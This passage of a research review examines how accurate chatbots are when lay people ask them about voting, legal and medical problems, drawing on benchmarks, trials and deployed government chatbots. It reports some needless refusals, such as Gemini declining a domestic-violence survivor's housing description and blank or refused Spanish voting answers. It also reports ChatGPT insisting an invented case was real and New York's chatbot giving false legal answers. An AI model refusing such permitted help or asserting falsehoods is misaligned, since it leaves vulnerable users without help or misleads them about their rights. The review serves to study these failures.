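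The chatbots also served Spanish speakers less well. In September the researchers began asking four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32 per cent of the voting answers were a refusal, an error message or blank, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. Only 15 per cent of the links to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A court has to pay to translate a guided interview, but the translation then applies the same rules as the original.

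### What counts as an error

Other voting tests in 2026 produced very different figures, partly because the testers counted different things. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that two models' error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 per cent of the time. The testers considered links to a state election website the most important measure of usefulness, and fewer than 40 per cent of answers included one.

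The error rate rises if testers count incomplete answers as errors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, assessed whether 2,400 answers from six models, covering ten states, were clear, complete and up to date in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

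Asking a chatbot for a whole document exposes more errors than asking it for one fact. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. For one Missouri address, ChatGPT listed a US Senate race that was not on the ballot. For a Wyoming address, Claude listed local politicians as candidates for federal office. The guides did not identify the voter's congressional district 48 per cent of the time.

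The table separates four kinds of error, using examples from these tests and from California's fee-waiver rule.

| Kind of error | Example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A Senate race that isn't on the ballot | The official ballot |
| Omission | A list of candidates with some missing | A complete list |
| Wrong jurisdiction | The Massachusetts income limit for a California applicant | The user's location |
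| Outdated rule | California's income limit from before July 2022 | The date when each rule took effect |

Answers based on the law of the wrong state or year are wrong for the user, but they are hard to spot because the rule is or was real and an official page may support it. Omissions are even harder to spot, since every sentence in the answer can be true. The immigration agency's reply about an eight-month trip abroad would pass a test that checked only for false statements. Graders should therefore report the four kinds of error separately, along with how many answers would lead someone to lose a right or miss a deadline.

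### How retrieval changes the errors

Early tests found mostly made-up or badly mistaken answers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that in a 2024 test on questions about federal court cases, models hallucinated at rates from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. The questions asked about particular cases, whose details are easy to make up, and the models answered from what they had learned in training. The figures don't apply to current products, which can search the web.

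Language models also did poorly on voting questions in 2024. About 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models, and the graders rated half the answers inaccurate. OpenAI had promised to direct people with voting questions to CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers mentioned it, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One answer wrongly implied that people with felonies in Nevada had to go through a process to regain their voting rights. The questions and graders differed from those of October 2026, so the fall from 50 per cent to 13.9 per cent doesn't measure progress exactly, but the improvement is probably real.

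With retrieval, a model invents less because it has text to work from, but it also picks up the mistakes in that text. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the errors in the voter guides to websites with incorrect information, which appeared to have been produced with help from AI. An auditor therefore has to check the source as well as the answer.

Gardner's researchers counted 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. Few people will open ten links, so the citations help an auditor more than a voter. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17 per cent of the citations and national outlets 10.8 per cent. A newspaper article about a registration deadline can be correct when it is published and wrong a year later.

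A company can also choose the sources in advance. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT would show information from Democracy Works, a voting organisation, when Americans asked about registration, polling places and other logistics. Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships did not prevent significant errors in the voter guides. However, the partnership OpenAI described covers only logistics, while the guides covered races and candidates. Similarly, if a court gives a chatbot only its own current forms, users may ask about things the forms don't cover.

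Current documents can also give the wrong answer when a question concerns past events. If someone disputes a California fee-waiver refusal from June 2022, the applicable income limit is 125 per cent of the poverty guideline, but a system that finds only the current page will answer 200 per cent. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) examines this kind of mistake using published Chinese judgments and official statutes. A deployer can reduce such mistakes by storing each rule's effective dates with its text and having the chatbot ask when the events happened.

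### Applying a rule from supplied text

Researchers can give a model the rule so that the model doesn't have to find it. *Confidently Wrong* tested eight models this way on 225 scenarios, asking them to decide whether a person or claim qualified under the rules. Some scenarios used British immigration requirements, and the rest used rules the researchers wrote on spacecraft certification and construction insurance.

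The models did well when a person could qualify by any of several routes. On 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement, frontier models made no mistakes. They did worse when exceptions had exceptions of their own. For instance, a rule might require a tenant to give 30 days' notice unless the home is unsafe, but still require notice if the tenant made it unsafe. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right (89.7 per cent). In all seven mistakes, it rejected someone or something that qualified.

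The researchers ran each of the seven scenarios ten more times, and the model got all 70 runs wrong, so the mistakes were not bad luck and asking the same chatbot again would not have helped the user. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, the model's chance of a correct answer on one of these runs was at most about 4 per cent.

By April, most of the failures had disappeared. The model's error rate on the spacecraft scenarios was 1.5 per cent, or one in 68, and GPT-5.4's score on construction insurance rose from 96.6 to 100 per cent with the same prompt. The suppliers had not announced a new version of either model. A deployer would have had to repeat the test to discover the improvement, and a later change could make the answers worse.

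The researchers also tried to fix the March failures by instructing the model to consider each exception separately. The new prompt reduced wrong rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrong acceptances, so accuracy fell to 64.7 per cent.

The same paper reports a perfect score for a rule-based program, but the researchers work for the company that sells it, and the score measures agreement with rules they wrote themselves. A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks that other researchers built. On that test, the program was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models, though some of its advantage over GPT-5.4 came from the format of the prompt. The results show that models from early 2026 could still misapply nested rules, but the size of the gap is specific to those models and tasks.

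### Tax calculations and unreliable answer keys

Tax returns look easier to grade because each line has one correct figure. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) compares returns that models prepared for the 2024 tax year with those from the tax software company Column Tax's program. The models received the taxpayer's details and wrote the return as simplified text because they could not yet produce the file format for electronic filing. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can calculate a return but does not test the filing step.

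*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tests legal reasoning more directly. Its baseline method gives the model all the relevant sections of the statute, a description of the facts and a question about one person's tax, so the model doesn't have to search for the law or ask for missing facts.

Even here the answer key can be wrong. RuleArena Tax is a set of 300 problems in which a model must apply tax rules. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) revised 27 of its answers because the original key let line 22 of the return fall below zero. If someone owes $1,000 and has $1,500 in credits that cannot reduce tax below zero, the line should be zero. The old key could carry a negative $500 into the rest of the calculation.

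Those 27 problems are 9 per cent of the set, so correcting their answers can move a model's score by up to nine percentage points in either direction. A model that followed the law lost marks under the old key. The scoring program can also introduce errors. It takes the first amount in the reply that matches its pattern, so if a model gives an estimate and then corrects it, the program may grade the estimate. Before relying on a published score, a deployer should have a lawyer check samples of the answers marked wrong and those marked right.

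### Legal aid intake rules

Legal aid organisations turn people away if their problem falls outside current priorities, which can change from week to week. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) tested whether language models could apply such rules without anyone encoding them first. They generated descriptions of tenants' problems with ChatGPT, rewrote them to reflect common and unusual cases, and chose 16. They worked out the right response to each under the rules of three Missouri programs, which gave 48 pairs of description and program. The right response was to accept the applicant in 18 pairs, deny in 25, and ask a question in 5.

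Eight models each received the unedited rules and one description. GPT-4-turbo gave the right response in 39 of the 48 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest, in 27. The researchers ranked the models by F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's "accept" responses, for example, that were right, and recall is the share of the cases it should have accepted that it did accept. The formula is

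F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4-turbo scored 0.82 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.56, averaged over the three responses and weighted by how often each was correct. Steenhuis and Westermann had refined the prompt on GPT-4-turbo, which they thought explained its lead over newer models. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model was best in general.

The errors across all eight models were 83 unnecessary questions, 49 wrong acceptances and 3 wrong denials. The instructions gave most weight to not turning away people who qualified, and the models followed that preference. Escher and Banovic recommended the same preference for benefits screeners.

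GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the answer key nine times. It was wrong in six of these cases, for example because it missed a requirement that disputes over security deposits involve more than $300. In two others the model was right and the researchers had misread the rules, since one Kansas City program accepts tenants at risk of eviction even before a court case. The remaining case was ambiguous. The model's F1 score also depended on the program's rules, at 0.94 under the St. Louis program's long, detailed rules and 0.69 under Mid-Missouri's, which list 12 grounds for accepting a case.

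A second test gave the model information in small pieces. A supervising attorney reviewed 11 simulated conversations and judged the result correct in 73 per cent of them, but found that in 63 per cent the model had failed to ask questions that would have improved the intake. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to process a description from a survivor of domestic violence whose landlord wouldn't renew the lease. A tool with a filter that blocks such descriptions could fail the people who most need it, and a test that left out refusals would not detect this problem.

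All of these models are now old. The 2026 results show how much the type of error depends on the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected eligible cases under a plain prompt and accepted too many cases under a revised one. A deployer can therefore choose, to some extent, which mistakes a model makes more often, but has to test the consequences of that choice.

### ChatGPT and JusticeBot in 2023

In an early study, *ChatGPT as an Artificial Lawyer?*, Tan, Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023) put the same three invented disputes to ChatGPT and JusticeBot, a rule-based guided interview about Quebec housing law. JusticeBot was developed by researchers with the province's housing tribunal, and more than 20,000 people had used it by 2023. In the disputes, one tenant had stopped paying rent, another withheld rent because of pests, and a third kept a dog for his mental health although the lease banned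 pets. ChatGPT had drafted the disputes, and the study's researchers also used it to write what a layperson might say, including common errors and missing facts.

ChatGPT interpreted what users wrote better than JusticeBot did. It coped with typos and confused descriptions, recognised bed bugs as a pest problem and answered follow-up questions. In the case about pests, its answer also discussed whether the tenant could reduce or suspend the rent. JusticeBot required users to choose from its options and decide for themselves whether their situation met a legal test, but gave them plain explanations and past cases to help. It could provide little information about situations its developers had not covered.

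JusticeBot was more accurate and complete than ChatGPT. Its questions covered facts that people often forget, such as whether they had notified the other side or when the rent was due. ChatGPT cited legal provisions that were close to the real ones but wrong on key points. It also invented a case, Tan v. Bailey, and when the researchers asked again, its answer was still that the case was real. The citation belonged to a different case, R. v. Jennings, and was from Ontario's Court of Appeal, although all three disputes were in Quebec.

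The study reported no error rates, and its three disputes are too few to estimate any. Its researchers came from the laboratory that developed JusticeBot. ChatGPT has since gained web search and source links, which make invented cases less likely and easier to spot, so JusticeBot's advantage in accuracy is probably smaller now. Even if ChatGPT's legal information is accurate, JusticeBot's fixed questions still collect facts that a user wouldn't think to mention. A new comparison would need to include web search, many more disputes and graders with no connection to either tool.

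### Clean questions and expert graders

In most legal tests of language models, someone has already done part of a lawyer's work. Lou and Shin point out that the questions put the facts in order, leave out irrelevant details and make the stage of the case clear. They argue that such tests measure the upper limit of a model's performance, while people without lawyers need to know the lower limit. The woman seeking a fee waiver would have "a household of two" in a test question, but in her own message she would probably write that three people live in her home.

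There is good evidence that real messages are harder to use. In a survey Lou and Shin cite, federal judges and court clerks complained that people without lawyers left out important information or buried it in a long story. In another study, retired judges who did not know who had written each claim gave lower ratings to lay people's claims than to lawyers' claims based on the same facts.

Models handle missing and buried facts poorly, according to research that Lou and Shin review. In one study, models filled in facts that users had left out, without telling them, and answered 41.1 per cent of the time. In another, models used information less well when it appeared in the middle of a long text. Training models to reason better made them 24 per cent worse on average at declining to answer when they should. Lou and Shin also rewrote some multiple-choice law exam questions to resemble lay people's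 messages, and three models performed worse.

Lou and Shin predict that better models could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without, but most of the research behind this prediction tested older models on tasks outside law. Newer models may ask more questions before they answer. Researchers could test this by giving each new model the same facts twice, once in a lawyer's summary and once in a tenant's own words.

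The voting tests avoid part of this problem because Gardner's researchers used phrases that people type into Google, and ISD added questions about disputed claims. But answering a question about a registration deadline requires few personal facts, while the right answer to a question about an eviction might depend on the date of a notice, the type of tenancy and whether the tenant told the landlord about repairs.

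Graders also read answers differently from the people who need help. They know which sentence matters, read to the end and recognise legal terms. A grader would accept a reply that told a parent to claim "costs" from the other side, but three of the students in the Ontario study misunderstood that word.

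## What happens when lay people use chatbots to decide

Tests of models on prepared questions leave out the person who has to describe the problem, make sense of the reply and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) included that person in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical problems to solve and randomly chose who would have a chatbot to help. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they collected the data.

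Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial on legal decisions. Stanford University (2026) reported in August that two of its research centres were running a randomised controlled trial as part of their work on courts and people without lawyers. Until results from trials like this one appear, the medical trial is the best evidence of what happens when untrained people use a capable model.

### Ten medical scenarios

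Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone has to decide whether to seek medical care, and revised them until all three agreed on the best choice. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts were important.

For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Three groups each used a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

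Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so it named one in a little under half of cases.

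The chatbots made no measurable difference to the level of care people chose, which is the actual decision. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The models were also weaker at choosing the level of care than at naming conditions, so a user who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten. The fall from 94.9 to 34.5 per cent in naming conditions is more striking, but scoring may explain part of it. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

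### Where the exchange broke down

The researchers searched every conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned, which shows how much accuracy was lost before the model replied and how much afterwards.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies in conversations with participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
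| Participants' final answers | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The rate fell about 26 percentage points between the first row and the second, mostly because the model didn't have the facts it needed. It fell at least another 34 points after that, although the right condition was already on the participant's screen.

To understand the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards a narrow answer. The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

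Accuracy was lost a second time when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these were right. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7 per cent were right, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. Some participants appear to have judged by tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

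Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models often scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about conditions for which users scored below 20 per cent. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario showed no relationship to the human scores. This is a reason for caution about legal tests in which a model writes or acts the layperson's part, as in the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with JusticeBot and the legal aid intake study.

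### How far the result carries over to law

In both legal and medical decisions, people don't know the rules that determine which facts matter, so they can't be expected to mention every relevant fact. The woman who needs a fee waiver might describe her rent, her divorce and her roommate but leave out her food stamps, which would be enough to qualify her. Doctors and lawyers deal with this by asking questions.

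The analogy is weaker in other respects. Legal facts are often in documents, and a user can paste an eviction notice or a lease into a chatbot word for word, whereas a patient has to describe a headache. The control group also had an unusually good alternative in the National Health Service, one trusted source for the whole country, while an American tenant may find pages about the wrong state or an old version of the law. A chatbot could therefore help more in law than it did in this trial. Legal mistakes may also be harder to correct. A patient who books a routine appointment will still see a doctor, who asks more questions, but a tenant who leaves a defence out of her answer may never get another chance to raise it. Participants in the trial received £2.25 and had no symptoms, whereas people with a court date are often frightened.

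The age of the models is a larger problem for applying the result now. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are far behind those available in late 2026. Newer models know more, but that only helps with the part of the failure caused by lack of knowledge, and progress has been uneven even there. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 medical cases to 22 ChatGPT models. The best model chose the right level of care 74 per cent of the time, and newer models were not better overall. It is still unknown whether users of the latest models make better decisions, because later trials with real users have measured other things.

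### What users leave out of a legal question

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people describe a legal dispute from memory, using Chinese civil cases. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of a real case for two minutes. They then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were suing, and asked whether they would win. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, but the law students included 86.6 per cent of the facts that mattered to the dispute and the others only 68.1 per cent. The sample is small, and people remember their own disputes better than a page they have read once. But both groups had the same two minutes to read, so memory alone can't explain the difference. Legal training probably helped the law students recognise which facts were worth remembering.

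The researchers then gave incomplete messages like these to three advanced models. The models told the user that important details were missing in only 4.2 to 7.3 per cent of cases. In 34.4 to 41.3 per cent, they predicted the result anyway.

A guided interview avoids most of this because its author decides what to ask. A fee-waiver interview asks about public benefits whether or not the applicant thinks they are relevant. This protects against missing facts much better than against wrong ones. Someone can still count a roommate as part of the household, and three of the Ontario students misread "costs" on a form with fixed wording. The author can also leave out a question, as the developers of the tax tool did with athletic scholarships, but a lawyer can find such a gap before release. With a chatbot, the missing facts vary from user to user, and nobody can list them in advance.

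### Chatbots that ask questions

Developers can also instruct or train a chatbot to ask for missing facts. Without this, models have rarely done so. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version they had adapted to ask questions. The 130 participants used both for their own health concerns, in random order. The ordinary model asked nothing in 90.1 per cent of its first replies, while the adapted one asked a specific question in 87.7 per cent. Participants rated the adapted version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time.

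In an earlier round of the same research, the chatbot asked questions, but only one participant answered them directly. The questions were buried in long replies, and people didn't notice them or took them as rhetorical. The researchers solved this by showing the questions in one column and the answer so far in another. Guided interviews don't have this problem, since the user sees one question at a time and can't continue without answering it.

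A much larger experiment, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), measured accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots, all running on an older Gemini model. One discussed whatever the user raised. Two worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, and one of those two could skip irrelevant questions. The other two chose their own questions. Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other clinician, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's five most likely explanations.

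All four chatbots that led the conversation were more accurate than the one that followed the user, by 27.6 per cent on average. The standard medical questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, and the model's own questions did so in 72.1 per cent. That difference is not statistically significant, though the results are also compatible with a ten-point advantage for the standard questions. This is encouraging for deployers, because lawyers can review a list of questions written in advance, and such a list did at least as well here as questions the model made up.

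The experiment scored the chatbot's list, not what people did after reading it, so it doesn't show whether they would choose the right explanation from five, as many participants in Bean's trial failed to do. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. The researchers gave 802 people the same Gemini model, with either a minimal prompt or a structured sequence of steps for preparing for a doctor's appointment. With the structured version, 73.8 per cent felt prepared, compared with 57.0 per cent with the other, and doctors judged more of the conversations to be thorough (67.2 against 50.6 per cent). But the doctors' and users' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated, so a deployer can't use a satisfaction survey to find out whether its chatbot gave good advice.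 Google developed the chatbots in all three of these studies and employed the researchers.

Asking questions helps less in the legal tests. Zhang and colleagues turned 432 Chinese judgments into consultations with important facts missing, and asked ten models to predict whether the court had granted each claim. The models could ask up to three questions, which another model answered as the client. The score measures agreement with the court, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

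| Model | No questions | Own questions | All the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking questions let the models recover between a quarter and two-fifths of the performance they lost because of missing facts. When the researchers arranged for the questions to miss the important facts, all three models did worse than if they had asked nothing. The models were worst at asking about sums of money, where the relevant facts come in many small pieces. A form that adds up income line by line is good at collecting such facts.

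The weakness seen in 2024 persists in these 2026 models. But the clients were simulated and answered cooperatively, and Bean's results suggest that real people would behave differently. Predicting a judgment is also harder than most of the tasks lay people need help with. A model could fail to predict how much rent a court would refund and still give correct advice on how to ask for the refund.

### A fixed questionnaire against a chat

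Symptom checkers are the medical counterpart of guided interviews. They ask about symptoms, usually with a fixed choice of answers, and suggest what kind of care to seek. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared one with a chat version made by the same company, Infermedica. In the chat, people described their problem in their own words, and a language model converted this into standard medical terms. The same program chose the next question and the result in both versions, so the comparison mainly concerns how people gave their answers.

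People finished 73 per cent of the questionnaires they started and 54 per cent of the chats. A completed chat took a median of 8 minutes 21 seconds, against 4 minutes 25 seconds for the questionnaire. The chats collected slightly more facts, 36 against 32, and 13.3 per cent of chat users mentioned a recent stressful situation, compared with 1 per cent of questionnaire users. Most of that difference probably came from one open question, asked only in the chat, about recent changes in the person's life. Anyone who runs a guided interview could add such a question, though staff would have to read the answers.

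The chat also introduced a new source of input error. In the company's own preliminary check, only 73 per cent of the medical facts that the model extracted from users' messages were correct. The model could enter the wrong symptoms even when someone described them accurately. In a legal tool, it might record the woman's after-tax income as her pre-tax income.

Few respondents in either group said they would follow advice to go to an emergency room. Among those who received that advice and answered a follow-up question, 10.5 per cent of questionnaire users and 23.7 per cent of chat users said they would go. The difference between these figures is unreliable because only 5.9 per cent of questionnaire users answered the question, against 31.2 per cent of chat users. It would also be unreliable to conclude that the chat caused the other differences, because people chose which version to use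 and the researchers work for Infermedica. But the low figures suggest that people may not follow advice, whether it comes from a fixed questionnaire or a conversation.

Direct comparisons of accuracy between such questionnaires and chatbots are scarce and mostly leave out real users. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the National Health Service's online questionnaire on ten invented cases. The models recognised all five emergencies but sometimes recommended emergency care unnecessarily in the other cases. The questionnaire underestimated the seriousness of one emergency and got the other five cases right. Ten cases are too few to rank the tools. A review cited in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* found that symptom checkers, language models and lay people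 all had moderate accuracy on average, and that symptom checkers varied the most. A deployer therefore can't assume that a tool is accurate just because its questions are fixed.

### Whose legal advice people would act on

In Bean's trial, people often failed to use good suggestions, but there is evidence of the opposite risk with legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 288 people in the United Kingdom. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from Reddit, and got a short answer to each from both GPT-4o and a specialist lawyer. In the first two experiments, participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the answers, from 1 to 9.

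| Experiment | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', though by at most half a point. When the researchers named the source, the difference shrank and was no longer significant, because people in that group were more willing to act on the lawyers' advice, not less willing to act on the model's. A label saying that a computer wrote the advice is therefore unlikely to make people more careful with it.

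In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer and which came from the model. They scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means there was a 59 per cent chance that they would rate a random answer from a lawyer as more likely to be a lawyer's than a random answer from the model.

The researchers didn't check whether the advice was right, so the results show how persuasive it was, but not whether people were wrong to trust it. Some of the published examples are still worrying. One person asked about a metal fence that the council had refused to allow. The model recommended complying with the council, but the lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed the model's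 advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

Another person gave the wrong name for a traffic law. The model repeated the name and explained what the law supposedly prohibited, while the lawyer worked out which Act the person must have meant. Lawyers correct mistaken premises in a first conversation, and a guided interview avoids the problem by never asking users to name the law.

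The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' and, by a standard readability formula, harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality or responded to the model's confident tone, but their experiments can't separate these explanations. People's willingness to act on the model's advice is compatible with the results of the medical trial, where participants had to choose among several suggestions. In both studies, participants had little basis for judging which advice was good.

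### What people ask chatbots for

In December 2025 and January 2026, JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people about real legal problems rather than scenarios chosen by a researcher. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3 per cent) had used a chatbot for help with it. Seventy-seven shared their conversations.

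Many asked direct questions about their rights, such as whether a landlord could keep a deposit. A guided interview could answer some of these. Other requests have no obvious place in a form:

- One person pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".
- Another asked whether it was normal for a solicitor to check a building's height on Google Maps.
- Someone whom a bailiff had contacted about an old tax bill wanted a script for the phone call.
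- Several had already written a complaint and wanted it to sound firmer, or friendlier.

People also asked for reassurance. In JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), one user asks what happens in court because "I'm scared about the process". A form can't respond to that fear. A chatbot can, but JUSTICE cites evidence that models trained to be warm are more likely to make mistakes and agree with false beliefs. A user who wants to hear that she has a strong case may be more likely to hear it, even if her case is weak.

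The researchers have not yet graded the replies or followed up the disputes, so the conversations show demand but not results. People also chose which chats to share, and probably held back the most embarrassing or painful ones. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, relies on users' own accounts of their results. Users described a good result in 50.0 per cent of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, and in 25.8 per cent where the other side had one. Nobody checked these accounts, and the gap may reflect differences between the disputes more than the advice.

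Only 6 per cent of the chatbot users in the British survey relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users turned to 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and they were somewhat more likely to have gone to an advice charity or helpline. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9 against 44.6 per cent), though the survey can't show whether they chose the chatbot over a solicitor or couldn't afford one. Experiments that give people a chatbot and a single question leave out these other sources, which could help people catch some of the chatbot's errors.

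Chatbot users were also younger and more likely to be male and employed. Among people with a recent legal problem, 26 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. A legal aid office that moved its help from the telephone to a chatbot would therefore probably lose some of the older clients who now call.

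## Public chatbots in service, and court filings written with AI

Anyone can take a legal problem to ChatGPT, but some governments have put their own chatbots on official websites, where people have more reason to trust the answers. New York City and Alaska's court system each offered one that used a language model to answer from official web pages. New York worked on its chatbot's errors after releasing it and having reporters find them, while Alaska spent more than a year looking for errors before release.

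### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised reliable information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages. In March 2024 two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that it got basic questions wrong. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* describes errors about tips, cash and housing vouchers. Days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported more errors for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot*.

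| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business take a cut of its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| Do landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Can an employer fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment? | Yes | No |
| Do businesses have to compost? | No | Yes |

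A city lawyer could have written the answers to all five questions in advance, and a scripted chatbot would have shown every user the same text. Staff could also have found these errors before launch by testing a short list of the questions that shopkeepers and landlords ask most.

Quartz noted that the city's own website already described this kind of rental assistance discrimination as illegal since 2008. Staff with access to the search results could have checked whether the chatbot had found that page, but a landlord reading the reply could not.

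The chatbot was also inconsistent. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and it answered no. Reporters from The Markup then sent the same words twice and got two replies, both very different from the one the lawyer received. They suspected that the city was changing the system, though the randomness in a language model's replies could also explain the differences. A tenant who complained about the first answer could not have reproduced it.

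Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that this was how new technology improves. One of his advisers compared it to the early days of MapQuest, the online map service. But a driver soon notices that a road isn't there, while a café owner who takes a share of the tips may not learn of the mistake until a worker files a complaint.

The city's page already warned that the chatbot might produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. After the first reports, the city strengthened the warning, calling the chatbot a beta product and telling people to check its answers against the links and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Such a warning also does little to help a business owner, since the city had built the tool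 to explain legal rules.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. Refusing more questions probably prevented some errors, but it also reduced coverage.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close the chatbot to help fill a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of running it was unclear. By 4 February the city had taken it down, about 22 months after the first reports of wrong answers. Those reports contributed to the closure, because a member of the mayor's transition team had read them and suggested closing the chatbot to save money.

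### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system wanted a chatbot that could guide people through probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property, the way staff on its family law helpline guide callers through a divorce. The National Center for State Courts provided an initial grant, and LawDroid, a legal technology company, built the Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), the project was supposed to take three months and took more than fifteen.

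The designers told AVA to answer only from the court's own material, but it hallucinated with every model they tried. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, although Alaska has no law school. Thomson Reuters reported that the team had compared versions of ChatGPT and Claude for accuracy and tone. Early versions of AVA offered condolences, but the team removed the condolences after people who tried the chatbot said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss.

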